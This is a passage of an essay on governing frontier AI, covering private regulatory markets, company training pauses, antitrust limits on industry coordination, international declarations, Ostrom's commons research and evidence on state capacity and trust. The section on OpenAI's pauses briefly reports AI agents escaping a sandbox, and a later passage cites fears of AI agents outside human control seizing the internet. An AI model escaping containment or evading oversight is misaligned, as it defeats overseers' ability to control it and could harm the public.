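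Technology firms have a great deal of what Mann calls infrastructural power, since a company with a billion users can change what all of them see overnight. But the firms also face considerable constraints. They lack the monopoly on force that Weber thought defined a state, so they can close someone's account but cannot arrest them, and their engineers and data centres are always on some government's territory.

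Bremmer describes a shift in power more than he recommends one. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, he recalls sketching two futures in which technology firms prevail and one in which states regain control of a divided internet. Csernatoni (2025), in *Corporate Geopolitics*, also sees technology firms becoming geopolitical actors, and concludes that governments must insist on transparency and accountability. If Bremmer is right about who holds the power, any workable plan for AI has to involve the companies, though this is not a reason to trust them with that power.

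### Private regulators with a public licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed a way to use private expertise without letting companies judge themselves. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what regulation should achieve and licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. Each AI company must hire one of them. That regulator turns the government's goals into technical requirements and checks that its clients meet them, while the government checks the regulators.

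The goals can be broad or precise. For self-driving cars, a government might ask regulators to maintain public confidence in road safety. For banks, it might set a numerical threshold for consumers' access to credit.

Private regulation could suit a government that is short of specialists. Private regulators could charge fees and pay salaries that a ministry cannot, and several could try different methods at once. The danger is that AI companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark answer that all regulators would have to meet the government's standard for achieving public goals, and would compete only to do so more cheaply or conveniently.

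That works if the government can measure the results. It can count road deaths every year, but a catastrophe might happen once or never. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1% chance. Over ten years, the strict regulator has about a 99% chance of a clean record and the lax one about 90%. The government would probably see two clean records and not know which licence to withdraw. It would have to judge the regulators' tests and methods instead, which requires the expertise it lacked in the first place. But judging five regulators takes fewer experts than judging every model.

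The state would keep the power to compel companies to buy regulation, since they could otherwise decline. Fees would replace some taxes. A company that found its regulator unreasonable could switch to another, which might settle some disputes without a court. Secrecy would be harder to arrange, because a regulator with several rival clients would learn the trade secrets of each, and testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information.

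### OpenAI's pauses

Companies sometimes restrain themselves, and they can do it much faster than a government could make them. OpenAI, for example, slowed its model development, partly through a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

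OpenAI also adopted a rule for when to pause future training runs and tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By contrast, American agencies take four years on average to make a rule, according to the official finding Pahlka cites.

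The August measures did not prevent a second episode. OpenAI announced that its AI agents had again escaped a "sandbox", a sealed-off computing environment, and that it was pausing training for a second time, Fortune reported on 26 September.

The pauses are evidence that a leading company will give up some time when it finds a problem. But OpenAI wrote the policy, judged the evidence and decided when to start again. If it had continued, its critics could not have stopped it and might not have known there was a problem. OpenAI's written rules also depend on legislatures, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions of covered models and risks from California and EU law.

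In late September, AI executives signed an accord to "self-police" after a meeting at the White House. The accord was "morally binding", according to Euronews (*AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026), so nobody has a remedy if a signatory breaks it.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the companies paused together, none would fall behind, but competition law may forbid them from agreeing to do so.

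On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. He feared that large numbers of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less.

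The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself. They argue that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They also do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

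The suit may well fail, because publicly praising a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing to act on it. But even a weak suit could make company lawyers nervous about safety talks. Amodei had foreseen this and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work need not wait for an exemption or legislation. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and claimed that efforts to limit AI are part of a "conspiracy".

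There are good reasons for legal scrutiny of agreements between competing companies. Companies allowed to agree to slow down for safety could also agree to hold back a cheaper product, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference. Someone other than the companies has to decide which agreements serve the public, so private coordination depends on the state even when companies want to do more than the government asks.

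### What international bodies can add

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, found that AI is advancing far faster than governments' capacity to regulate it, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Many safety assessments come from the companies that develop the technology, and UNRIC's *AI explained* says the panel wants stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards. The panel also wants countries to invest in technical expertise and institutions so they can govern AI on their own terms.

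The panel assesses evidence but does not regulate. It may help small and poor countries most, because governments that cannot afford their own AI scientists can at least read the same findings as richer ones. Its next report will go to a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants to go further. In November he called for a global framework for managing the risks of AI.

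A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, for which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted leaders and AI executives on 9 November. The first signatories included six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The list published a day later in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

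The promises vary in strength. Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and the known risks, and to building ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, so that people can compare models. They only recognise the value of better reporting on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

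The Élysée's version of the text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification as an urgent need. The Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves the word out. The difference matters little in practice because neither version gives anyone the power to verify anything.

The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but "competent national authorities" set or recognise those standards and oversee compliance. An agreement meant to share the burden thus leaves enforcement to national governments. In a country without such an authority, companies would have little to comply with. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, said that he had nothing against the text but that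 it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

International bodies usually depend on governments for all four of the state's functions. The UN cannot tax anyone and relies on contributions from its members. Its Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto them. The International Court of Justice can settle a dispute only between states that accept its jurisdiction. Governments are also reluctant to give foreign inspectors secrets about weapons or their most advanced AI models. The European Union can do more, because its members have agreed to apply its laws and its courts can hold them to that agreement. But it has this power only because capable member states were willing to grant it.

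### Many authorities instead of one

Even without a world government, several weak authorities might manage together what none could alone. The best evidence comes from Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. She studied shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. Many economists had concluded that people would ruin such resources unless the state controlled them or divided them into private property, because a herder who adds a cow to a common pasture keeps all the profit and bears only part of the damage.

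Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a resource often prevent its overuse themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, villagers have for centuries let each family send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it can feed through the winter. This rule is easy to check and ties each family's share to its own land. Other communities failed, including some Turkish fisheries. Ostrom compared the cases and identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet.

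| Ostrom's condition | How well frontier AI meets it |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly. Few companies can train the best models, but anyone can download an open one |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Poorly, as conditions change within months |
| Users can help change the rules | Companies can, but most people at risk cannot |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Weakly, since outsiders see little of what happens inside a company |
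| Penalties that start small and increase | Well for late paperwork, badly for a catastrophe |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Hardly at all between rival companies |
| Governments let users organise themselves | In dispute, as the antitrust suit shows |
| In large systems, layers of authority that fit together | Only beginning |

Frontier AI does not fit Ostrom's conditions well. Her villagers could also recover from mistakes, because an overgrazed meadow usually grows back. And her conditions explain how a group protects something its members share, which is different from protecting outsiders. A price-fixing cartel could meet most of them while harming its customers. Villagers who overgraze a pasture mainly hurt themselves, but a reckless AI company could do the most harm to people who never chose to take part.

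Elinor Ostrom's work on "polycentric" government, in which several independent authorities overlap, may be useful here. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), describes studies of police forces in American cities. Small departments tended to do better than large ones at patrolling and answering calls, while larger organisations were better at running crime laboratories. For AI, this suggests dividing the work by task. A hospital regulator may be the best judge of a diagnostic tool, while tests for dangerous abilities need a few well-equipped centres.

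When authorities overlap, one may also catch what another missed. But companies may have to satisfy several sets of rules, and each authority may assume that another is watching. When two authorities disagree, someone has to decide between them. In the American cities Ostrom studied, that was usually a state or federal court.

### Making society harder to hurt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put most weight on resilience, society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think governments can rely on keeping those models out of the wrong hands. They see making models behave as intended as one defence among many, and resilience as the most neglected.

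Their title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and professional habits. Many AI executives take only AI's power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that expectation, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. People in the opposite corner want to protect existing institutions and make technology fit around them.

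Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, optimists predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but ask how trials could be made faster. They regard institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. The article launches a research organisation, so it offers an agenda more than results. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier paper by two of them, proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. It warned that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies.

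Resilience has a great advantage over Bostrom's preventive policing because it does not depend on finding the attacker first. In his example, police who stopped 99 percent of 8,000 dangerous people still missed 80. If better defences cut the damage from each attack by 90 percent, those 80 would do as much harm as eight would have done before. Without better defences, the police would have to stop 99.9 percent of attackers to reduce the harm to that level.

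Partial protection can end an outbreak of a contagious disease, but only if it prevents enough infections. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If vaccines and air filters prevent half of those infections, each infected person still infects 1.5 others on average and the outbreak keeps growing. If they prevent 70%, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out.

Getting from half to 70% probably takes a government. A shopkeeper who installs a filter pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to people her customers would otherwise have infected. Shopkeepers will therefore buy too few filters unless the state subsidises them from taxes or requires them in a building code. Resilience depends less on the state for secrecy, since software firms already keep newly discovered flaws quiet until they have a fix. But victims still need a court to decide who pays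 for the damage.

The obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe may also slow defenders more than attackers. Hospitals and water companies adopt new defences slowly because they have to agree budgets, train staff and follow rules. A small criminal group has few such obstacles and might use a new model within days. Attackers do face other problems, particularly in biology, where they need materials and laboratory skill. In software, defenders can also move fast, because a company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. But refitting the ventilation in a country's schools would take years, and a government that struggles to regulate AI might struggle with that too.

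## Whether states have in fact grown weaker

Several of these arguments assume that governments are weaker than they used to be, and Suleyman and Bhaskar make decline one of their four premises. Decline could mean that a government has become worse at carrying out its decisions, lost people's trust, or lost control of public order. One kind of decline does not imply the others, since trust can collapse while the tax office works as well as ever.

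### Retreat or myth

Scholars debated the decline of the state long before frontier AI. In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), the British political economist Susan Strange claimed that governments had lost their control over markets and, on many important matters, were now controlled by them. Money could cross borders almost instantly, and new technology cost so much to develop that firms had to sell it worldwide. Some of the authority that governments lost had passed to telecoms companies, insurers, large accounting firms and mafias, among others. Strange thought some of it had disappeared, leaving nobody in charge.

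The Australian political scientist Linda Weiss replied in *The Myth of the Powerless State* (1998). She thought writers on globalisation had exaggerated its effects, and that governments differed enormously in how well they helped their industries adapt. She also suspected politicians of encouraging the myth because it gave them an excuse for unpopular policies. The book came out at a bad time for her argument, just after a financial crisis hit South Korea, one of the states she admired. Weiss later argued that Korea was vulnerable because its government had already given up much of its control over investment.

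Strange and Weiss could both be right. Strange argued that states had lost ground to markets and firms, but she accepted that governments were interfering in daily life more than ever, so evidence of busy and well-funded states does not refute her. A regulator that hires ten AI specialists has more capacity than it had last year, but if each company it watches hires a hundred, it has fallen further behind them. Most measures of capacity compare states with other states or with their own past, so they don't capture this kind of decline.

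### Estimating capacity from 21 clues

Hanson and Sigman provide the most thorough measure of the ordinary kind. Nobody can observe state capacity directly, so they estimate it from 21 observable indicators, such as how often a country holds a census, how much of its tax revenue comes from income taxes and how experts rate its officials. They assume that each indicator equals a constant, plus the country's capacity multiplied by a weight, plus some error.

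The method is similar to judging pupils' ability from their marks in several exams. Marks are better evidence of ability when able pupils reliably do better in the exam than when the results depend mostly on luck. Nobody knows the pupils' abilities or the quality of the exams beforehand, so Hanson and Sigman's software estimates both together, by looking for the combinations of state capacities and indicator weights that make the observed figures most plausible. Because many combinations fit fairly well, each country gets a range of likely scores as well as a best estimate. Just as pupils can miss exams, countries can lack figures for some indicators, and the typical country has figures for 12 of the 21 in a given year.

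Some indicators track estimated state capacity much more closely than others. The World Bank's rating of a country's statistical system has a correlation of 0.83 with estimated capacity, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for the number of police officers per person is only 0.03.

Hanson and Sigman checked the index against an experiment in which economists posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries. About 60% came back. Among countries with similar incomes, those scoring one point higher on the index, which runs from about −2.3 to 3, returned 21 percentage points more of the letters on average, and returned them 69 days sooner. The post office is a small part of any state, but the index's ability to predict something so concrete is reassuring.

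State capacity rose in most countries between 1975 and 2015. It fell most in Somalia, Libya, Venezuela, Syria, Kuwait and Iraq, none of which is a rich democracy. The rich democracies scored high in 1975, and most countries that did so still scored high in 2015. On this evidence, there was no general decline over those forty years.

However, the index would probably miss a moderate decline in a rich democracy. Three of the indicators are World Bank ratings that cover only 72 countries, mostly poor ones. Others, such as the age of the state and its control over its territory, barely change in a stable country. The government of such a country could lose half its food inspectors and still hold a census, control its territory and collect income tax.

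As of July 2026, the series in Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) also stopped at 2015, before the pandemic, the recent cuts to the US civil service and every frontier AI model. It can show that rich democracies had capable states then, but not whether they still do.

### Newer measures and taxes

More recent scores are less encouraging. The World Bank rates government effectiveness on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5, based on perceptions of public services, the civil service and policy-making. The Economics Observatory, a British research site, reports that the UK's score fell by 0.65 between 2005 and 2024, more than Afghanistan's, which fell by 0.54. Britain still scores far higher, but its drop is large for a country that fought no war at home. *A falling star* (Knudsen, 2023) uses the 2022 Berggruen Governance Index and finds that US state capacity had been declining for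 years, although the provision of public goods had held steady.

These scores depend heavily on opinion, and people who dislike a government's policies may also rate its competence lower. Agreement between the indexes offers little reassurance. The World Bank's score and the Hanson–Sigman index have a correlation of 0.91, but much of that comes from the large gaps between countries such as Denmark and Somalia. Two indexes could rank those countries identically and still differ on whether Britain had improved. In *Good data on good government*, Dolan (2024) compared eight governance indexes and found that they moved closely together but sometimes led to different answers to the same specific question.

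Tax figures depend less on opinion. According to the OECD's revenue statistics, its member countries collected an average of about 25% of national income in tax in 1965 and about 34% in 2023. The US share has stayed at roughly a quarter. States that were losing the ability to raise revenue would not show this pattern, but the rise does not prove that states became more capable, since it may only reflect political choices.

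### The cuts to the US federal workforce

The United States has seen the sharpest recent change in any rich democracy's bureaucracy. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the civil service. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers 22 large agencies. Nearly 378,000 people left them during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. By January 2026 the agencies had lost more than 11% of their staff. Staff numbers fell by about 1% at the Department of Homeland Security and by over 45% at the Department of Education.

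The fall then slowed but did not reverse. OPM's *Workforce Changes*, a page from the government's personnel office, shows 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than on 20 January 2025, though some defence figures are incomplete.

Rogelberg (2026) says in *'We're begging'* that the federal workforce is the smallest in 60 years. But *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Historic Exodus Under Trump Revealed*, a Daily Beast summary of a Washington Post analysis, says it was last this small in Barack Obama's first term. The two probably rely on different counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes postal workers in its total, which was 2,683,000 in February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), while the personnel office leaves them out. The count without postal workers is more useful for studying regulation. It makes the cut seem less historic, but the cut is just as large.

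The number of government employees is a poor guide to state capacity. In 1965 the United States had about 14 federal employees for every 1,000 people, and it now has about eight. Most of that fall happened gradually, as the population grew and the workforce did not. Over the same decades the federal government took on environmental protection and health insurance for older people, while relying more on computers, contractors and state governments.

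Which employees left may matter more than how many. By the Post's count, about 85% of those who departed in the first 18 months resigned or retired, and about 32,000 were fired, so employees largely decided which skills the government would lose. Akram (2026) argues in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size.

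Replacing that expertise could be slow. UA.News' *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965* reports that employees under 30 made up 7.9% of the workforce in January 2026, down from 8.9% in September 2024, and that nearly half of all staff are within ten years of retirement age. The government has started a programme to hire 1,000 engineers and other technical specialists to help agencies use AI. Elizabeth Linos, who studies public management at Harvard, thinks the mass cuts may discourage young people from applying.

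So far, few public failures trace clearly to the cuts. Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *The Government Cut People First. Here’s What the Record Shows It Cost* compares 12 federal failures since January 2025 with audits, court rulings and agencies' own statements. Official records connect only two to lost capacity. The tax agency fell behind on paper returns, and the disaster agency FEMA left up to 84% of helpline calls unanswered after the Texas floods of July 2025. FEMA had earlier halved the extra staff available for such surges.

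One writer chose the 12 cases, so two out of 12 can't be taken as a general failure rate. Audits also take years, and the loss of a specialist may go unnoticed until one is needed. For example, a government that has lost its experts on a rare pathogen will seem to work normally until that pathogen appears.

### Trust in the government of the day

Since 1958, American pollsters have asked people how often they trust "the government in Washington" to do what is right. Those who answer "just about always" or "most of the time" count as trusting. Bell (2025) collects the results in the Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government*.

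| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | 77% | 80% | 73% |
| December 1978 | 29% | 33% | 26% |
| October 2001, after the 9/11 attacks | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| May 2024, under Biden | 22% | 35% | 11% |
| September 2025, under Trump | 17% | 9% | 26% |

*The party columns include people who lean towards each party.*

Most of the fall in trust happened between 1964 and the late 1970s, during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal. Trust recovered twice, in the 1980s and around 2001, but it has rarely reached 30% since 2007. It was already below 30% in 1978, so social media and AI cannot fully explain American distrust.

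The party figures also show that people's answers depend heavily on who is president. Between May 2024 and September 2025, Democrats' trust fell by 26 points and Republicans' rose by 15. But partisanship does not fully explain the figures, because people now trust the government much less even when their own party holds the presidency. In February 2006, under a Republican president, 53% of Republicans trusted the government, twice the share that did so under Trump in 2025.

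Surveys from 2026 suggest that trust has fallen further. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in the government's handling of domestic and international problems, and in all three of its branches, is at record lows in Gallup's polling. Truthout's *Nearly 9 in 10 Americans Say There’s “Widespread” Corruption in US Government* (2026) reports that Gallup also found 89% of Americans believe corruption is widespread in government, up from 73% in 2024. Among Democrats the figure rose from 57% to 91%, as one might expect after a change of president. Among Republicans it barely fell, from 87% to 83%, even though their own party had taken over.

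Americans have also lost some confidence in one another. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 51% trust the American people's judgement in a democracy, and that trust has stayed below 60% since 2018. In Levi's theory, people comply partly because they expect others to, so this decline could weaken compliance. The evidence is only indirect, because Gallup asked about political judgement rather than obedience.

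The United States is not typical. In the OECD's 2023 survey of 30 countries, about four in ten people trusted their national government, meaning they rated their trust at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. The share ranged from about a fifth in Czechia to about three fifths in Switzerland. Any theory that democracies in general have lost their people's trust must explain why most people in Switzerland trust their government.

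Trust also differs between politicians and the offices that carry out policy. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson et al., 2025) combined more than 3,000 surveys from 1958 to 2019. Across democracies, trust in parliaments, governments and parties generally fell in recent decades, while trust in the police, courts and civil service held steady or rose. This is fairly good news for regulators, who belong to the second group, though the surveys stop before the pandemic.

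### The right to rule

A person can think the president incompetent or dishonest and still accept that he won the election and that his government's laws bind everyone. Pew's question does not distinguish between these beliefs. Asking whether people accept election results comes closer. In an AP-NORC (2026) poll, 34% of Americans trusted official certifications of the 2026 midterm results "a great deal" or "quite a bit" to be accurate, 33% had moderate trust and 32% had little or none. KSL's *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* puts the share with high trust at 40% in 2024. Two thirds of Americans therefore have at least moderate trust in the procedure that decides who governs, four times the share who trust the government to do what is right. But a third with little or no trust is a lot for a democracy, because peaceful transfers of power depend on losers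 accepting defeat.

People's behavior is better evidence than their poll answers. The US tax agency estimates that people voluntarily paid about 84% of the tax they owed for 2001 on time, and 85% for 2022. Trust in the government fell by more than half between those years, but tax compliance barely changed.

Most of this is probably explained by employers deducting tax from wages, so it is a less serious problem for Levi's account than it may look. The agency estimates that people fail to report about 1% of income from which someone else has withheld tax, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. A state hardly needs people's trust where it can see what they are doing. AI developers and small laboratories are currently more like people whose income nobody else reports, because governments see little of what they do unless they choose to report it.

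### Do people want governments to regulate AI?

People can distrust government without wanting less of it. The Living Library's *Americans' Views of Government* summarises a Pew report that described both "decades of distrust" and "enduring support" for the government's role, and opinion about AI follows the same pattern. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Thinking that AI is developing too fast is not quite the same as wanting regulation, but Pew asked about regulation directly in a survey published in April 2025. It found that 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far.

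Confidence in the regulator is often lower, as in 2026 British polling reported by The National, but it varies widely between countries. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI, 89% of Indians said they did, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks.

Low public trust may be less of an obstacle than it seems for the rules that matter most. A law on frontier AI applies to a handful of companies, whose reasons for complying or not have little to do with public opinion. Trust matters more when a rule has to reach millions of users, or when a government asks people to accept a sacrifice, such as slower growth, to guard against a danger they cannot see. A government that people distrust can probably still inspect a data centre, but it would have more trouble persuading them that an emergency is real.

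### Order on the street

Weber defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force, and that monopoly looks fairly secure in rich democracies. The FBI estimates that the US murder rate fell from 9.8 per 100,000 people in 1991 to 5.0 in 2024, despite a sharp rise in 2020. In most of western Europe the rate is around 1. Better policing explains only part of the fall, since hospitals now save more victims and populations are older, but the murder rate would not normally fall by about half in a state that was losing its monopoly on force.

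Some states have become weaker in Hobbes's sense, but they are mostly not the ones that host frontier AI companies. Ecuador's murder rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 in 2018 to about 45 in 2023, as drug gangs took over prisons and ports. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the standard count of wars, recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records begin in 1946.

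### Order online

Murder rates don't measure the kind of harm that AI is most likely to increase first. Two events in October 2026, with very different outcomes, are more relevant.

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

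The public was protected mainly by researchers, programmers and website owners rather than by police or soldiers. A society can evidently be safer than its government alone could make it, which supports what Kapoor and colleagues say about resilience. But because people outside law enforcement and the military did most of the protecting, the good outcome is weak evidence that governments can keep their promise of protection. The outcome also depended on the researchers finding the flaws first and choosing to report them.

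Late that month, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. After investigating, Binance described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI, so the theft is better evidence of the risks of using AI carelessly than of AI making criminals stronger.

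The theft does, however, show much about the limits of a state's protection. American investigators could name the culprit within weeks, but by then the theft had happened, and they cannot arrest people whom another government shelters. The United States could not protect Binance, even though in 2023 its prosecutors had been powerful enough to make the company plead guilty to breaking money-laundering rules and pay about $4.3 billion. This weakness is hardly new, since no state has ever been able to police a hostile state's territory, but the internet has made that limit matter to people who live thousands of miles from any border.

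### How far the premise of decline holds

Rich democracies in general did not lose state capacity up to 2015, and a decline since then is unproven. A decline is more plausible in Britain, where ratings of government have fallen for two decades, and in the United States, which has lost many experienced officials and not replaced them. Even there, the damage probably varies by agency.

Trust in politicians has clearly fallen in the United States and, to a lesser extent, in many other democracies. But the American collapse happened about fifty years ago, so it cannot by itself explain why governing has become harder recently. Belief in the government's right to rule has held up better than trust, but the dispute over elections threatens that belief.

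The claim that states have grown weaker has the poorest support on physical order, at least in the rich democracies. Governments may never have had the control over online activity that they are supposed to have lost. These conclusions rest mostly on American evidence, with some from Britain and the rest of the OECD. They provide little information about China, where some of the leading AI companies are based and people have reasons to be careful about what they tell pollsters.

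## What the COVID-19 pandemic shows about capacity and trust

Tax revenue and staff numbers describe a government in an ordinary year. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-measured recent test of how governments handle a sudden crisis, because the virus reached almost every country within months and researchers have compared the results in detail.

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and ranked the United States first and Britain second. By the end of 2020, both had reported far more COVID-19 deaths per person than most of the countries ranked below them. Researchers have since found some evidence both that the index measured the wrong things and that the death figures were misleading.

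### Trust and infections in 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It studied infections separately from the share of infected people who died, since preventing infection and treating patients are different tasks. Official figures miss many cases, so the study used estimates of infections based on reported cases, hospital figures, deaths and antibody surveys.

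They then adjusted for conditions that governments cannot quickly change. For infections, these were the season, income per person, population density, the share of people living less than 100 metres above sea level, and a rough indicator of earlier exposure to similar viruses. For deaths among the infected, they also adjusted for age and health risks such as obesity, smoking and lung disease. Age alone explained about 47% of the differences between countries in how deadly an infection was.

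After these adjustments, none of the preparedness indices had a meaningful association with infections or with deaths among the infected. Neither did democracy, income inequality, trust in science or the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness. But countries had fewer infections if they had more trust in government, more trust between people, or less corruption.

Bollyky and colleagues estimated how infections would have changed if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. If the link between trust and infections is causal, that much trust in government might have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%), and that much trust in other people might have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%).

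Trust probably worked by changing behaviour. Among richer countries, those with more trust vaccinated more of their people. Trust had no significant association with the share of infected people who died, which makes sense if trust mainly affects whether people follow advice on avoiding infection.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that the link is fully causal. Bollyky and colleagues tested each social factor separately, so the results for trust may partly reflect other conditions. Trust between people, for example, tends to be low where corruption and inequality are high. The trust surveys also ran from 2017 to 2021, so some answers may reflect how well a government had already handled the virus. The infection figures are uncertain too. The estimate for Afghanistan is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 507 to 1,111.

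The lack of a statistically significant result for government effectiveness also needs careful interpretation. Bollyky and colleagues tested 28 factors, so they set a very strict threshold for significance, which reduces the risk of flukes but makes a modest real effect easier to miss.

### Why a capable state can look worse than it is

Simple comparisons of COVID-19 death rates are unfair to capable states. These states tend to have older populations, because their people live longer, and they record a larger share of their deaths.

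Suppose two countries have a million people each. In both, the virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of younger ones. The more capable country limits infections to 10% of its people, but 20% of those infected are over 65. In the less capable country, 20% of people catch the virus, but only 5% of those infected are over 65. The more capable country records 75% of its COVID-19 deaths, and the less capable one records 10%.

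| COVID-19 deaths per million people | More capable country | Less capable country |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 810 | 69 |
| Actual | 1,080 | 690 |
| If 10% of people in each country were over 65 | 590 | 1,180 |

In the capable country, 20,000 older people catch the virus and 1,000 of them die, along with 80 of the 80,000 infected younger people. Official figures make its record look almost 12 times as bad as the other country's. When every death is counted, it still looks more than one and a half times as bad. The capable country in fact halved the risk, but this becomes clear only when both countries are given the same age structure.

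The shares of deaths recorded in the example are close to real ones. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate that official figures included 74.6% of COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries up to the end of 2021, but 8.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. Many researchers therefore prefer to use excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, a 2022 study of health research systems, notes that Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India did worse than the United States by this measure.

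Early studies made preparedness look harmful because they did not adjust for age and uncounted deaths. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for both and still found no benefit from preparedness.

### Studies in which capacity mattered

Gisselquist and Vaccaro (2021), in *COVID-19 and the state*, distinguish a state's authority (its monopoly on force), its capacity and its legitimacy. Before adjustment, more capable states had reported more deaths by 15 November 2020. But after adjustment for income, testing, age, population density and region, they had fewer cases, fewer deaths and fewer deaths per case. Authority was more weakly related to these outcomes, and legitimacy was not clearly related to any of them.

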